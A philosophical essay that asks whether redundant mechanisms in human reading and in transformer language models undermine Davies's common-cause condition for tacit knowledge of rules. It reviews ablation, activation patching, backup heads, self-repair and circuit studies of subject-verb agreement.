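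Some patients have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words normally, which is a problem for the triangle model. Its defenders reply that people differ in how much their reading relied on meaning before the injury. Coltheart has called this reply circular, since researchers rarely have independent evidence of how a patient used to read. *Do You Read How I Read?* gives the reply some indirect support, because it reports systematic differences in reliance on meaning among healthy readers.

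*NDRA* proposes a model with a single route, but in its survey of existing models it reports the best simulation results for a hybrid, the Connectionist Dual Process model. This model keeps a store of words but replaces the explicit letter-sound rules with a simple network. The distinction between whole-word and part-word processing therefore has good support, but there is much less agreement that the part-word process consists of separate rules.

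### Does the rule cause a familiar word?

Suppose a skilled reader sees *desk* and says it correctly. If the dual-route cascaded model is right, the rule for initial *d* and the entry for *desk* both help to cause the first sound. The state behind the rule also helps to cause the first sound of other regular words that begin with *d*, and of invented words such as *dosk*.

The reader then meets the common-cause demand for this rule on the at-least-one reading. The reader also meets it on the exactly-one reading, because each entry is used for only one word and so can't be a second common cause. Even List meets the demand on the some-state-each reading, and the reader does too.

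The rule for final *k* may be different. If the entry for *desk* fixes the last sound before the rules apply, the rule for *k* contributes to *dosk* but not to *desk*. No single state then contributes to every final *k*, so the reader fails the demand whether it requires at least one such state or exactly one. Yet it would be odd to conclude that someone who pronounces both ends of *dosk* with equal ease knows the rule for its first letter but not the rule for its last.

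Practice makes this result even harder to accept. A child who sounds out *desk* letter by letter uses the rule for *k*. Under the strict demand, the child could stop knowing that rule once practice made the entry for *desk* fast enough to preempt it.

The solo test gives a better answer because it depends on what the rule could do without the other mechanism. Reading invented words comes close to this test in healthy readers, because those words have no entries of their own. Patients with surface dyslexia provide similar evidence for familiar regular words, which they can read even when their store of words is badly damaged. By this standard, a skilled reader knows both rules. Even so, the rule for *k* does not explain the last sound of *desk* if the entry alone produced it.

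The triangle model makes it harder to find a state for each rule. The direct connections that help produce the /d/ in *desk* also help produce other sounds, including the irregular vowel in *pint*. If the direct pathway contributes to the pronunciation of familiar words even when meaning also does, the whole pathway is a common cause of every initial /d/, but it is equally a common cause of the outputs under every other letter-sound rule.

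If one state can embody many rules, as the critic of Davies's condition suggested in 1998, the reader can meet the demand on the at-least-one interpretation. The reader also meets it on the exactly-one interpretation if we count the pathway as a single state, but not if we count each widely shared connection separately. If Davies's condition requires a separate component for each rule, the reader fails it, even though the network pronounces invented words about as well as a system with explicit rules.

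## Searching a language model for a second mechanism

Researchers can switch off any part of a language model, run the model again on the same sentence, and then switch the part back on, whereas psychologists who study reading depend on injuries that they didn't choose and can't undo. This lets model researchers carry out removals that the equations for M1 and M2 only describe.

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. It turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones, and a small network that processes each word's list separately. Every component reads the running total of what came before and adds its own output. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each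 possible next word. The model's inner states, called activations, are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher can record any of them, overwrite it partway through a run, and let the calculation continue.

### Ablation, patching and restoring

English verbs agree with their subjects, so after "The manager" a model should prefer "is" to "are". We can measure this preference by subtracting the logit for "are" from the logit for "is". To find out whether an attention head contributes to the preference, we can ablate it, which means overwriting its activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average over many texts, which is usually better because 0 may be an unusual value for that head.

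Activation patching replaces a head's activation on one sentence with its activation on another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with the manager example. The researcher runs the model on "The managers" and saves the head's activation, then runs the model on "The manager" and records its preference for "is". The researcher then repeats the run on "The manager" with the saved activation in place of the head's own. The change in preference between the last two runs measures the head's effect.

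Mean ablation is like removing M1 from the reader, while patching is more like making M1 output /d/. If a second head still indicates that the subject is singular, the patched model has conflicting signals, and the result depends on how its later layers combine them.

Patching can also go in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish "noising", which puts an activation from the altered sentence into a normal run, from "denoising", which puts a normal activation into a run on the altered sentence. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is enough to restore it. If the behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough on its own, noising only one has no effect, but denoising one restores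 the behaviour.

### Mueller's argument

Most searches change one component at a time, applying the but-for test to each. Mueller argues that they therefore systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons both raise the activation of a third, and either alone would bring it close to its maximum. Removing one hardly changes the third neuron's activation, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws the same lesson for philosophers, that a component may have helped produce a behaviour even if the behaviour persists when the component is ablated.

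Mueller expects single ablations to do better with preemption, where they should find the working component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect one would keep the output unchanged and single ablations would find neither. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backups in language models seem to be imperfect, and cite a study in which they restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is often large enough to notice.

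One reply to Mueller is that causation in a network is a matter of degree, as in Lewis's theory of influence. A head that can't change which verb the model scores higher may still change the gap between the scores. Mueller answers that each of several similar components can still have a very small effect on its own. Researchers also tend to keep only the components above a chosen cut-off, which turns the graded measurements back into a list of causes and non-causes.

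If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing those kinds. That would weaken another reply, that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller does concede that when components have similar effects, those effects often add up, and each component then has a visible effect of its own.

### Four tests on an invented example

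Suppose a model's preference for "is" after "The manager" is 4.0. It falls to 3.9 when we remove head A, to 3.9 when we remove head B, and to 0.2 when we remove both. These numbers are invented, and "remove" here means mean ablation. A search for redundancy would go through four tests in order:

1. Remove each component on its own.
2. Leave the components found so far switched off, and test each of the others again.
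3. Remove components in pairs.
4. Start from a damaged run and restore one component at a time.

In the first test, removing either A or B alone lowered the model's preference by 0.1. A researcher who ignores effects below 0.5 would discard both. Even one who kept them, and assumed their effects add, would expect a preference of 3.8 after removing both.

In the second test, with A already off, removing B has a much larger effect, lowering the preference from 3.9 to 0.2. But the researcher has to know to switch off A first, and the first test gave little reason to choose it. So Mueller thinks overdetermination may be harder to find than preemption, where the working component often gives researchers a starting point.

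The third test needs no starting point. Removing A and B together lowers the preference by 3.8, which is 3.6 more than the sum of their separate effects. The fourth test starts with both heads off, which leaves a preference of 0.2. Restoring either head alone brings the preference back to 3.9, so either is enough when the rest of the model is intact. A and B therefore each pass the solo test for this sentence.

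The result can depend on which damaged run we use. In a run on "The managers", B carries plural information. If we restore only A's singular activation, B may counteract it, and the preference for "is" may not recover. This would show that A can't outweigh B's opposing effect, but not that A depends on B to produce the preference.

As with M1 and M2, these tests can't show whether B was working all along or was a backup. To find out, we can remove A and freeze B at the activation it had in the intact model. If B was already supplying the singular signal, the preference stays near 3.9. If B was idle and would have started only in A's absence, freezing it keeps it idle, and the preference drops to about 0.2. Halpern's 2015 definition handles backups with the same step.

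### The cost of testing combinations

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. They form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every pair on 1,000 sentences would take more than ten million runs and would still miss some redundancy. If any one of three heads is enough to produce a behavior, the third can still produce it after the other two are removed. Counting combinations of all sizes, there are 2^144, or more than 10^43.

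Researchers can test every combination of heads within a small group. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did this for ten heads, which required 1,024 combinations. It is hard to know which ten to choose. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the model's weights, the connection strengths fixed by training, to sort heads into communities. It then compares the losses from removing a few known heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. If the first two losses don't add up to the third, the community may contain redundant heads that single ablations missed.

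*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops the second of the four tests into a search method. The researcher supplies a set of components known to matter. The method measures the effect of removing every other component, first with the known set on and then with it off, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows when the set is off. With three known heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs per sentence, two for each of the other 141 heads and two shared runs for comparison.

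Gong and colleagues also prove that some such comparison is necessary. An idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation in the intact model, the same effect when removed, and the same sensitivity to small changes, so no score based only on those measurements can tell them apart.

They tried the method on a task for which earlier researchers had already identified eight backup heads. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The result depended on switching off the right heads. When they switched off other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than guessing.

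They also applied the freezing test. With the three main heads off, freezing the method's eight top-ranked heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer by a further 0.90, while freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27. Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The method's rankings agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Telling "either suffices" from "both needed"

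*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways components can combine their effects on a later component. In an AND gate, all the inputs are needed. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes part of the effect.

Chen and colleagues show that noising can find every connection in an AND gate but not in an OR gate, that the reverse is true of denoising, and that either can find every connection in an ADDER gate. They therefore run both searches and compare the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates.

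To check this sorting in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections to the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one made little difference. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads that earlier research had assigned the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that the inputs to an OR gate are alternatives and the inputs to an AND gate are parts of one mechanism.

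The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising results and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by making both searches return about the same number of connections. Even so, the proportions of the three gates depend on the search method. One type of search found nearly equal numbers of each, while another found far more ADDER gates. The number of OR gates is therefore not a reliable measure of how redundant a model is.

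Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how two components interact by subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect. If L stands for the loss from removing or patching something, the interaction is:

L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

The table applies this formula to the invented example and two variations on it. The intact model's preference for "is" is 4.0 in each row.

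| How A and B combine | Preference without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Both needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| Each adds its share | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A positive interaction means that each component matters more when the other is gone. We expect this of redundant components, but other components can interact this way too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push the model towards the wrong answer, and push less strongly when certain other heads are off. These pairs also have positive interactions, although neither head could replace the other.

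They also compare noising and denoising for each head separately. When restoring a head helps much more than removing it hurts, something else in the model probably compensates for its removal, but the comparison doesn't identify what. It picked out four known backup heads, but three of them had almost no interaction with the main heads they were supposed to replace.

Aghilar and colleagues object to using a single number for each pair of components. For example, a stairwell light with three switches might be on whenever an odd number of them are up. The light depends on all three switches, but some standard scores are zero for every pair. Two components can also be redundant in one context and cooperate in another, and a single score would not show this.

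Aghilar and colleagues instead divide each component's contribution into three parts. The unique part is the least the component adds in any context. The redundant part is what it adds alone minus that minimum. The synergistic part is the most it adds in any context minus what it adds alone. In the invented example, A adds 3.7 when B is off and 0.1 when B is on, so its unique part is 0.1, its redundant part is 3.6 and its synergistic part is 0. If both heads were needed, A's whole contribution of 3.8 would be synergistic.

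### Unnatural activations

These tests all depend on the altered model still being a reasonable guide to the original. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common methods push activations outside the range that the network normally produces. Even an average of normal activations can be one that the network never produces. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle, but whose average is at the centre.

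An unnatural activation can cause damage unrelated to the rule, and it can also make a restoring test succeed for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier research in which patching worked through an otherwise dormant parallel pathway, and notes a dispute about how often this happens. A pathway that only an artificial activation can trigger is not a backup in the relevant sense, because the model would never use it otherwise.

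Another problem is that patching changes how a component operates on one run, but the common-cause demand concerns standing states. In a language model, the best candidates for standing states are the weights, which stay the same from one sentence to the next. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that patching activations and ablating weights measure different things, and that redundancy often makes their results differ. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the weights behind the component are necessary.

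### Narrow test sentences

"The manager" and "The managers" differ by one word, which helps isolate the effect of number. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that interactions tend to shrink as the two sentences become more alike. For agreement sentences that differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On two tasks with less similar sentences, the correlation was about 0.51. A search that uses only pairs of very similar sentences could therefore miss redundancy that would show up with other pairs.

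Testing a narrow range of sentences can also make different mechanisms look redundant. Suppose head A tracks the grammatical subject and head B tracks the nearest noun. Both favour "is" after "The manager", but only A does after "The manager of the shops". B doesn't implement the agreement rule, even though it gives the right answer in the simpler case.

Averaging over sentences can also hide a division of labour. Suppose A handles half the test sentences and B handles the other half. Removing A leaves a preference of 4.0 on B's sentences and 0.2 on A's, for an average of 2.1. Removing B gives the same average, and removing both leaves 0.2. The table shows the same figures for two heads that each add a share on every sentence. One can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the sentences separately, which the common-cause demand already requires.

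### Cut-off thresholds

A cut-off of 0.5 excludes both heads in the invented example. A cut-off of 0.05 would keep them, but might also keep many heads whose small effects have nothing to do with agreement. A cut-off that works in one set of experiments may not work in the next. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* reports a threshold that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in its first 14 tests and then failed in the other 25.

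Some searches discard components one at a time and leave them off. If such a search tests A first, removing A causes a drop of only 0.1, so the search discards it. Removing B then causes a drop of 3.7, so the search keeps B. If the search tests B first, it discards B and keeps A. The order of the search therefore determines which component is on the final list, and a researcher who sees only that list will think that the model has one mechanism for agreement.

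## What redundancy in language models shows about tacit knowledge

Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense. Budding argues that language models can, and her main evidence is an experiment in which researchers rewrote a fact inside a model. Researchers have also found what look like backup mechanisms in such models, so she has to account for redundancy too. The findings concern facts, names, grammar and arithmetic, and a result about one of these may not hold for the others.

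### Budding's argument

Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It completes every prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", however it is worded. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris serves as a rule, and the differently worded prompts are the inputs the rule covers.

Davies sets three constraints on crediting this network with tacit knowledge of the rule. Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to represent something, as sentences do. Causal systematicity is the common-cause demand: one component has to help produce "Paris" in response to all the Eiffel Tower prompts. Syntactic structure requires all those prompts to share some property inside the network that determines how the network processes them. (Davies's "syntactic" refers to physical properties of the input, not to grammar.)

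Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the constraint on syntactic structure. In such a network, a word's pattern of activity depends on its context, so "coffee" has one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee share no single property, they may set off different processes.

Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. She therefore requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together, and suggests that the model will then tend to process them in the same way. She grants that it is difficult to confirm that they take identical paths through the model.

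The weaker constraint makes redundancy more of a problem. If all the Eiffel Tower prompts shared one property, and that property selected the mechanism, the same mechanism would handle them all. But two prompts can lie close together and still fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the prompts M1 handles and those M2 handles. Causal systematicity therefore needs separate evidence, for which Budding turns to an experiment published by Meng and colleagues in 2022.

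Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model stores a fact. They corrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. The most important activations were in the middle layers, in the small networks that process each word separately. Meng and colleagues suggested that these networks work like a store of keys and values, in which the representation of "Eiffel Tower" is a key that retrieves what the model has learned about the tower.

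They then changed the weights so that the same key retrieved a new value, chosen to make the model answer "Rome". The change usually carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, and it left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited network is a causal common factor. She argues that if the model had memorized each prompt separately, the edit would have changed the answer to only one.

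In her dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), Budding draws on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to set criteria for such experiments. She assesses two methods of intervening on models and concludes that at least one probably identifies tacit knowledge.

### What a successful edit shows

After the edit, one state can produce the same answer to many differently worded prompts. But this doesn't show that the original state caused the original answers.

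Suppose a model scores each city and answers with the highest-scoring one. Before the edit, Paris scores 6 and Rome scores 0. The edit makes component A add 10 to Rome's score and nothing to Paris's. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if A had supplied all, half or none of Paris's original score.

| A's original contribution to Paris | Scores after the edit | Paris's score if A is removed instead |
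|---|---|---|
| 6 | Rome 10, Paris 0 | 0 |
| 3, with 3 from component B | Rome 10, Paris 3 | 3 |
| 0, with 6 from component B | Rome 10, Paris 6 | 6 |

The model answers "Rome" in every row, including the last, where A had nothing to do with the original answer. If A responds to the name of the tower, the edit will also carry over to paraphrases in all three cases. Removing A does distinguish the cases, because it leaves B's contribution in place without adding a stronger one.

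Lewis's theory of influence gives a similar reason for caution. It covers only alterations that are not too distant from what actually happened, and a new value that researchers have optimized to produce "Rome" may be very distant.

When Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, they found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified in the first step. Budding concludes that the first step may not reliably locate the common factor. She also points out that networks are often redundant, so several layers might store the same fact.

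Redundancy would explain Hase's result, but so would two other possibilities that, unlike redundancy, don't involve a second mechanism. The layers might be successive stages of one mechanism, so that changing any stage changes the answer. Or the edits might be strong enough to override whatever else the model does.

The restoration step is better evidence about the original state, because it puts back the model's own activations rather than an invented replacement. But it measures only what matters for a particular answer. To show that the model meets the common-cause demand, researchers would have to remove or restore the same state for each paraphrase. Until they do, the editing experiment shows only that one state can control many answers, not that one state actually produced them.

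### Names, backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model concerns names. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2022 Wang and colleagues found three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they removed those three, eight backup heads seemed to take over.

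Gong and colleagues report that, in this case, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57, and that removing the three main heads changes it by only 0.28. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2023 in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. When they ablated a layer, later layers partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced such self-repair partly to the way models rescale their activations and partly to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

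Mueller classified both the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like a backup switching on is usually the removal of an inhibiting effect.

They gave four models true and false statements and asked for a verdict on each. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply removing these core neurons, the researchers changed their signal by degrees. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is a signal that favours neither verdict, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict, and found that its contribution E was close to a straight line:

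E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core signal favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because the more the core neurons favour a verdict, the harder the component pushes against that verdict. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

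The straight line is evidence against backups, because a backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the core signal is weak enough, and then rise. The counterweights instead responded in proportion to the signal, and many opposed the right verdict even in the intact model.

Those four models were judging facts, but Ahmad and colleagues also examined the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

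Gong and colleagues' freezing test shows that a change in the suspected backups helped to limit the damage from losing the main heads, but not whether these components began to raise the preference for the right name or only stopped lowering it. The preference dropped further when they could not respond to the loss, which had seemed to show that they were backups, but a counterweight would give the same result. Suppose the main heads contribute 3 and a counterweight contributes −1, for a total of 2. If we remove the main heads and the counterweight moves to 0, the total is 0. If we remove them and freeze the counterweight at −1, the total is −1.

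A negative slope is compatible with either possibility, but the value of "own" can distinguish them. If it is well above zero, the component supplies some of the right answer without the main signal, whereas if it is about zero, the component only stops opposing the answer.

Both processes may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M in which researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve earlier information. As they did so, backup heads contributed more, and suppression by another group of heads fell almost to zero. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads did not respond as they had to full removal. Their response therefore seems to depend on more than the loss of one direct input.

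A pure counterweight is not a second mechanism for the rule, because it opposes whatever name the main heads favour, right or wrong. It carries no information of its own about which name is right, and it would fail the solo test because it could not produce the name without the main heads.

### Subject-verb agreement

Early research on grammar suggested that models might have more than one mechanism for a single rule. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues tested which neurons affected a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They found two distinct mechanisms, depending on the sentence's structure, and that models used similar neurons for sentences with similar structures.

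More recent research has found more sharing. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Using sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", where a phrase separates the subject from the upcoming verb, they found a circuit (a set of connected components) of just 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Within the head, nearly all the relevant information lies along a single dimension.

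Yao and colleagues then tested the same circuit on sentences with other structures. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared under mean ablation. They also patched in the circuit's activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. A score of 100% on this second test would mean that changing the circuit's activations had the same effect as changing the subject itself.

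| Sentence type | Preference lost when the circuit is ablated | Shift when its number signal is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet" | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause with the noun as its subject ("The key that opens the cabinet") | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with the noun as its object ("The key that the guard carries") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
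| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

These results suggest that one mechanism is mainly responsible for the models' behavior on all the structures tested. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, and activations from the simplest sentences had only a weak effect on the others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also supports sharing, in this case across types of agreement.

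Yao and colleagues do not refute Finlayson and colleagues, who studied earlier models. But another experiment shows why finding different components doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that five Pythia models use to copy a sequence they have already seen. They varied how common the words were and repeated each search three times, producing 75 circuits.

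The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. A smaller experiment on agreement had similar results. Makou and colleagues conclude that when several connections can each work without the others, the search method keeps only some of them, and small differences between inputs can change which ones it keeps.

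Their method can detect a difference when there is one. They trained small models to copy from the prompt when it contained one cue and to give a memorized answer when it contained another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components, and the search method also found the difference. To test Finlayson's two mechanisms in the same way, researchers would have to check whether the neurons for one sentence structure could handle the other.

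Yao and colleagues also found that a mechanism can change while behaviour stays much the same. After 2,000 steps of training, Pythia-1b chose the right verbs for 99.0% of the test pairs and relied mainly on two heads in its last layer. After 143,000 steps, the figure was 94.8%, and the model relied mainly on a head in an earlier layer. The most important head also changed in six of ten training runs of a smaller model.

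The common-cause demand allows for this if we apply it to a model at one stage of training. The early model and the final model can both have tacit knowledge of agreement, even though different states constitute it. If we required one state to have caused everything the model had produced since step 2,000, the model would fail the test, although its grasp of the rule had hardly changed. Similarly, people may keep their knowledge of a rule while the brain state that constitutes it changes.

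In models that handle several languages, the scope of the rule also matters. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) cites evidence that some neurons serve grammar in more than one language and others in only one. A model with separate mechanisms for English and French agreement could still meet the demand, because these are arguably two rules, but separate mechanisms for two kinds of English sentence are harder to reconcile with it, because one rule covers both.

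### Sorting the cases

The next table gives the arrangement that each case most resembles, and whether one state seems to help cause every output under the rule.

| Case | Closest arrangement | One common cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower edit | Unknown | Not shown |
| Name heads with real backups | Backup | Yes, if the main heads never fail |
| Name heads with pure counterweights | A single mechanism | Yes |
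| Hydra effect | Backup, at least in part | Yes, if the ablated layer never fails |
| Finlayson's two agreement mechanisms | Division of labour | No |
| Agreement in Pythia-1b | Trumping | Probably |
| Copying in the Pythia models | A single mechanism with spare connections | Probably |

In the backup cases, an experimenter made the main mechanism fail, so the backup's behavior after that failure is no evidence that it helps cause the model's ordinary outputs. If the main heads also failed on some ordinary sentences, and the backups supplied the names in those sentences, the model would no longer meet the demand on either the at-least-one or the exactly-one reading.

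Agreement in Pythia-1b resembles trumping because the main circuit usually prevails when its signal conflicts with the others. The intact model's preference for the right verb averages 3.48, which makes that verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. When Yao and colleagues swapped the circuit's number signal, the average fell to −2.29, so the model preferred the verb that matched the circuit even though the rest of the model still had the original subject. But when they ablated all the components from which they had chosen the circuit, the average was still 0.58, so the remaining routes, which include a weaker head in the last layer, slightly favoured the right verb.

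The answer for Pythia-1b is only "probably" because these figures are averages, which could hide a few sentences on which the circuit contributes nothing.

Finlayson's models do not meet the demand if each of their two mechanisms handles a different group of sentence structures. The models could still have tacit knowledge of two narrower rules, one for each group, just as a reader might know a rule for *b* that applies only before certain letters.

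None of these cases resembles a race. This is to be expected, because a transformer produces the next word only after its last layer has contributed, so no component can settle the word by finishing first. Races, which cause the most trouble for the demand, may therefore not arise within a single prediction.

### Has anyone found true overdetermination?

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *Representation in large language models* calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but it uses the term interchangeably with redundancy, which is a broader category.

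Part of the disagreement is about which output to explain. The agreement rule requires a model to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet", but it doesn't specify how strong the preference must be. Suppose the main circuit alone would make "is" the more likely verb, and the remaining routes alone would too. The two then overdetermine the choice of verb, even though removing either would weaken the preference. The averages from Pythia-1b suggest this may happen on many sentences, but they don't show it for any particular one.

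Mueller had in mind a stricter case, in which a second component adds almost nothing to the effect of the first. The best candidates are the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2025, where cutting one connection to a later component made little difference. Cutting a connection leaves the head at the other end running as before. If a second head's normal signal was enough to make up for the loss, that head was already active, not an idle backup. But these gates concern components inside the model and don't show that either head would be enough for every output under a rule.

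*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for a model's answer to a question. But a group that is sufficient in a test may not have contributed to the answer in the intact model. The choice of test also matters, since setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons. So it is still an open question whether strict overdetermination of a whole rule occurs in language models.

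### Parallel mechanisms and understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models normally use several mechanisms at once. They see this as the clearest sign of how far the models differ from human minds, but not as a reason to deny that the models understand anything. Their examples fit several of the seven arrangements.

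To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of how the answer ends. None of these determines the answer alone, so they are parts of one mechanism, just as M1 and M2 are when a reader needs both. If the same parts contribute to every sum, the model meets the demand.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network that for a while had both a general mechanism and something like a look-up table. The network learned to add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock but with 113 positions. It first memorized the sums it was trained on and got most others wrong. Later it developed a general method that treats numbers as angles and adds the rotations. While the network had both, the researchers switched off each in turn to see how well the other performed. Further training then removed the memorized sums because it penalized large weights.

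This network was like List at the start and like Syst at the end. Its accuracy on the training sums was almost perfect at both stages, so that accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. In between, the network met the at-least-one reading of the demand if the general method contributed to the memorized sums as well as to new ones.

A model trained on the board game Othello fits the demand less easily. Preliminary research suggests that it predicts legal moves using many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just placed a piece on a certain square and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. This is division of labour on a large scale, since each rule handles a few positions and no single mechanism seems to handle them all.

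Beckmann and Queloz also describe models that contain a general circuit for responding to the logical form of an argument, but in which other mechanisms can outweigh that circuit when the content is implausible. Such a model may be less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. If the logical circuit could handle every case alone, it would pass the solo test, even though it doesn't explain the answers where other mechanisms outweigh it.

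Some philosophers hold that the deepest understanding relies on a few principles, which would count against a model with thousands of narrow rules. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can't keep many rules in mind at once. A language model has no such limit, so it may not need to rely on only a few principles to understand.

That reply is less helpful for tacit knowledge. The common-cause demand requires something common to all the outputs, because Evans and Davies wanted to explain why the outputs fit one rule, not merely why each occurred. A larger memory doesn't explain that. The demand doesn't require economy, so a model with one general mechanism and a thousand narrow ones can meet it. But if the Othello model has only narrow rules, one could agree with Beckmann and Queloz that it understands something about the game and still deny that it tacitly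 knows the general rule for which moves are legal.
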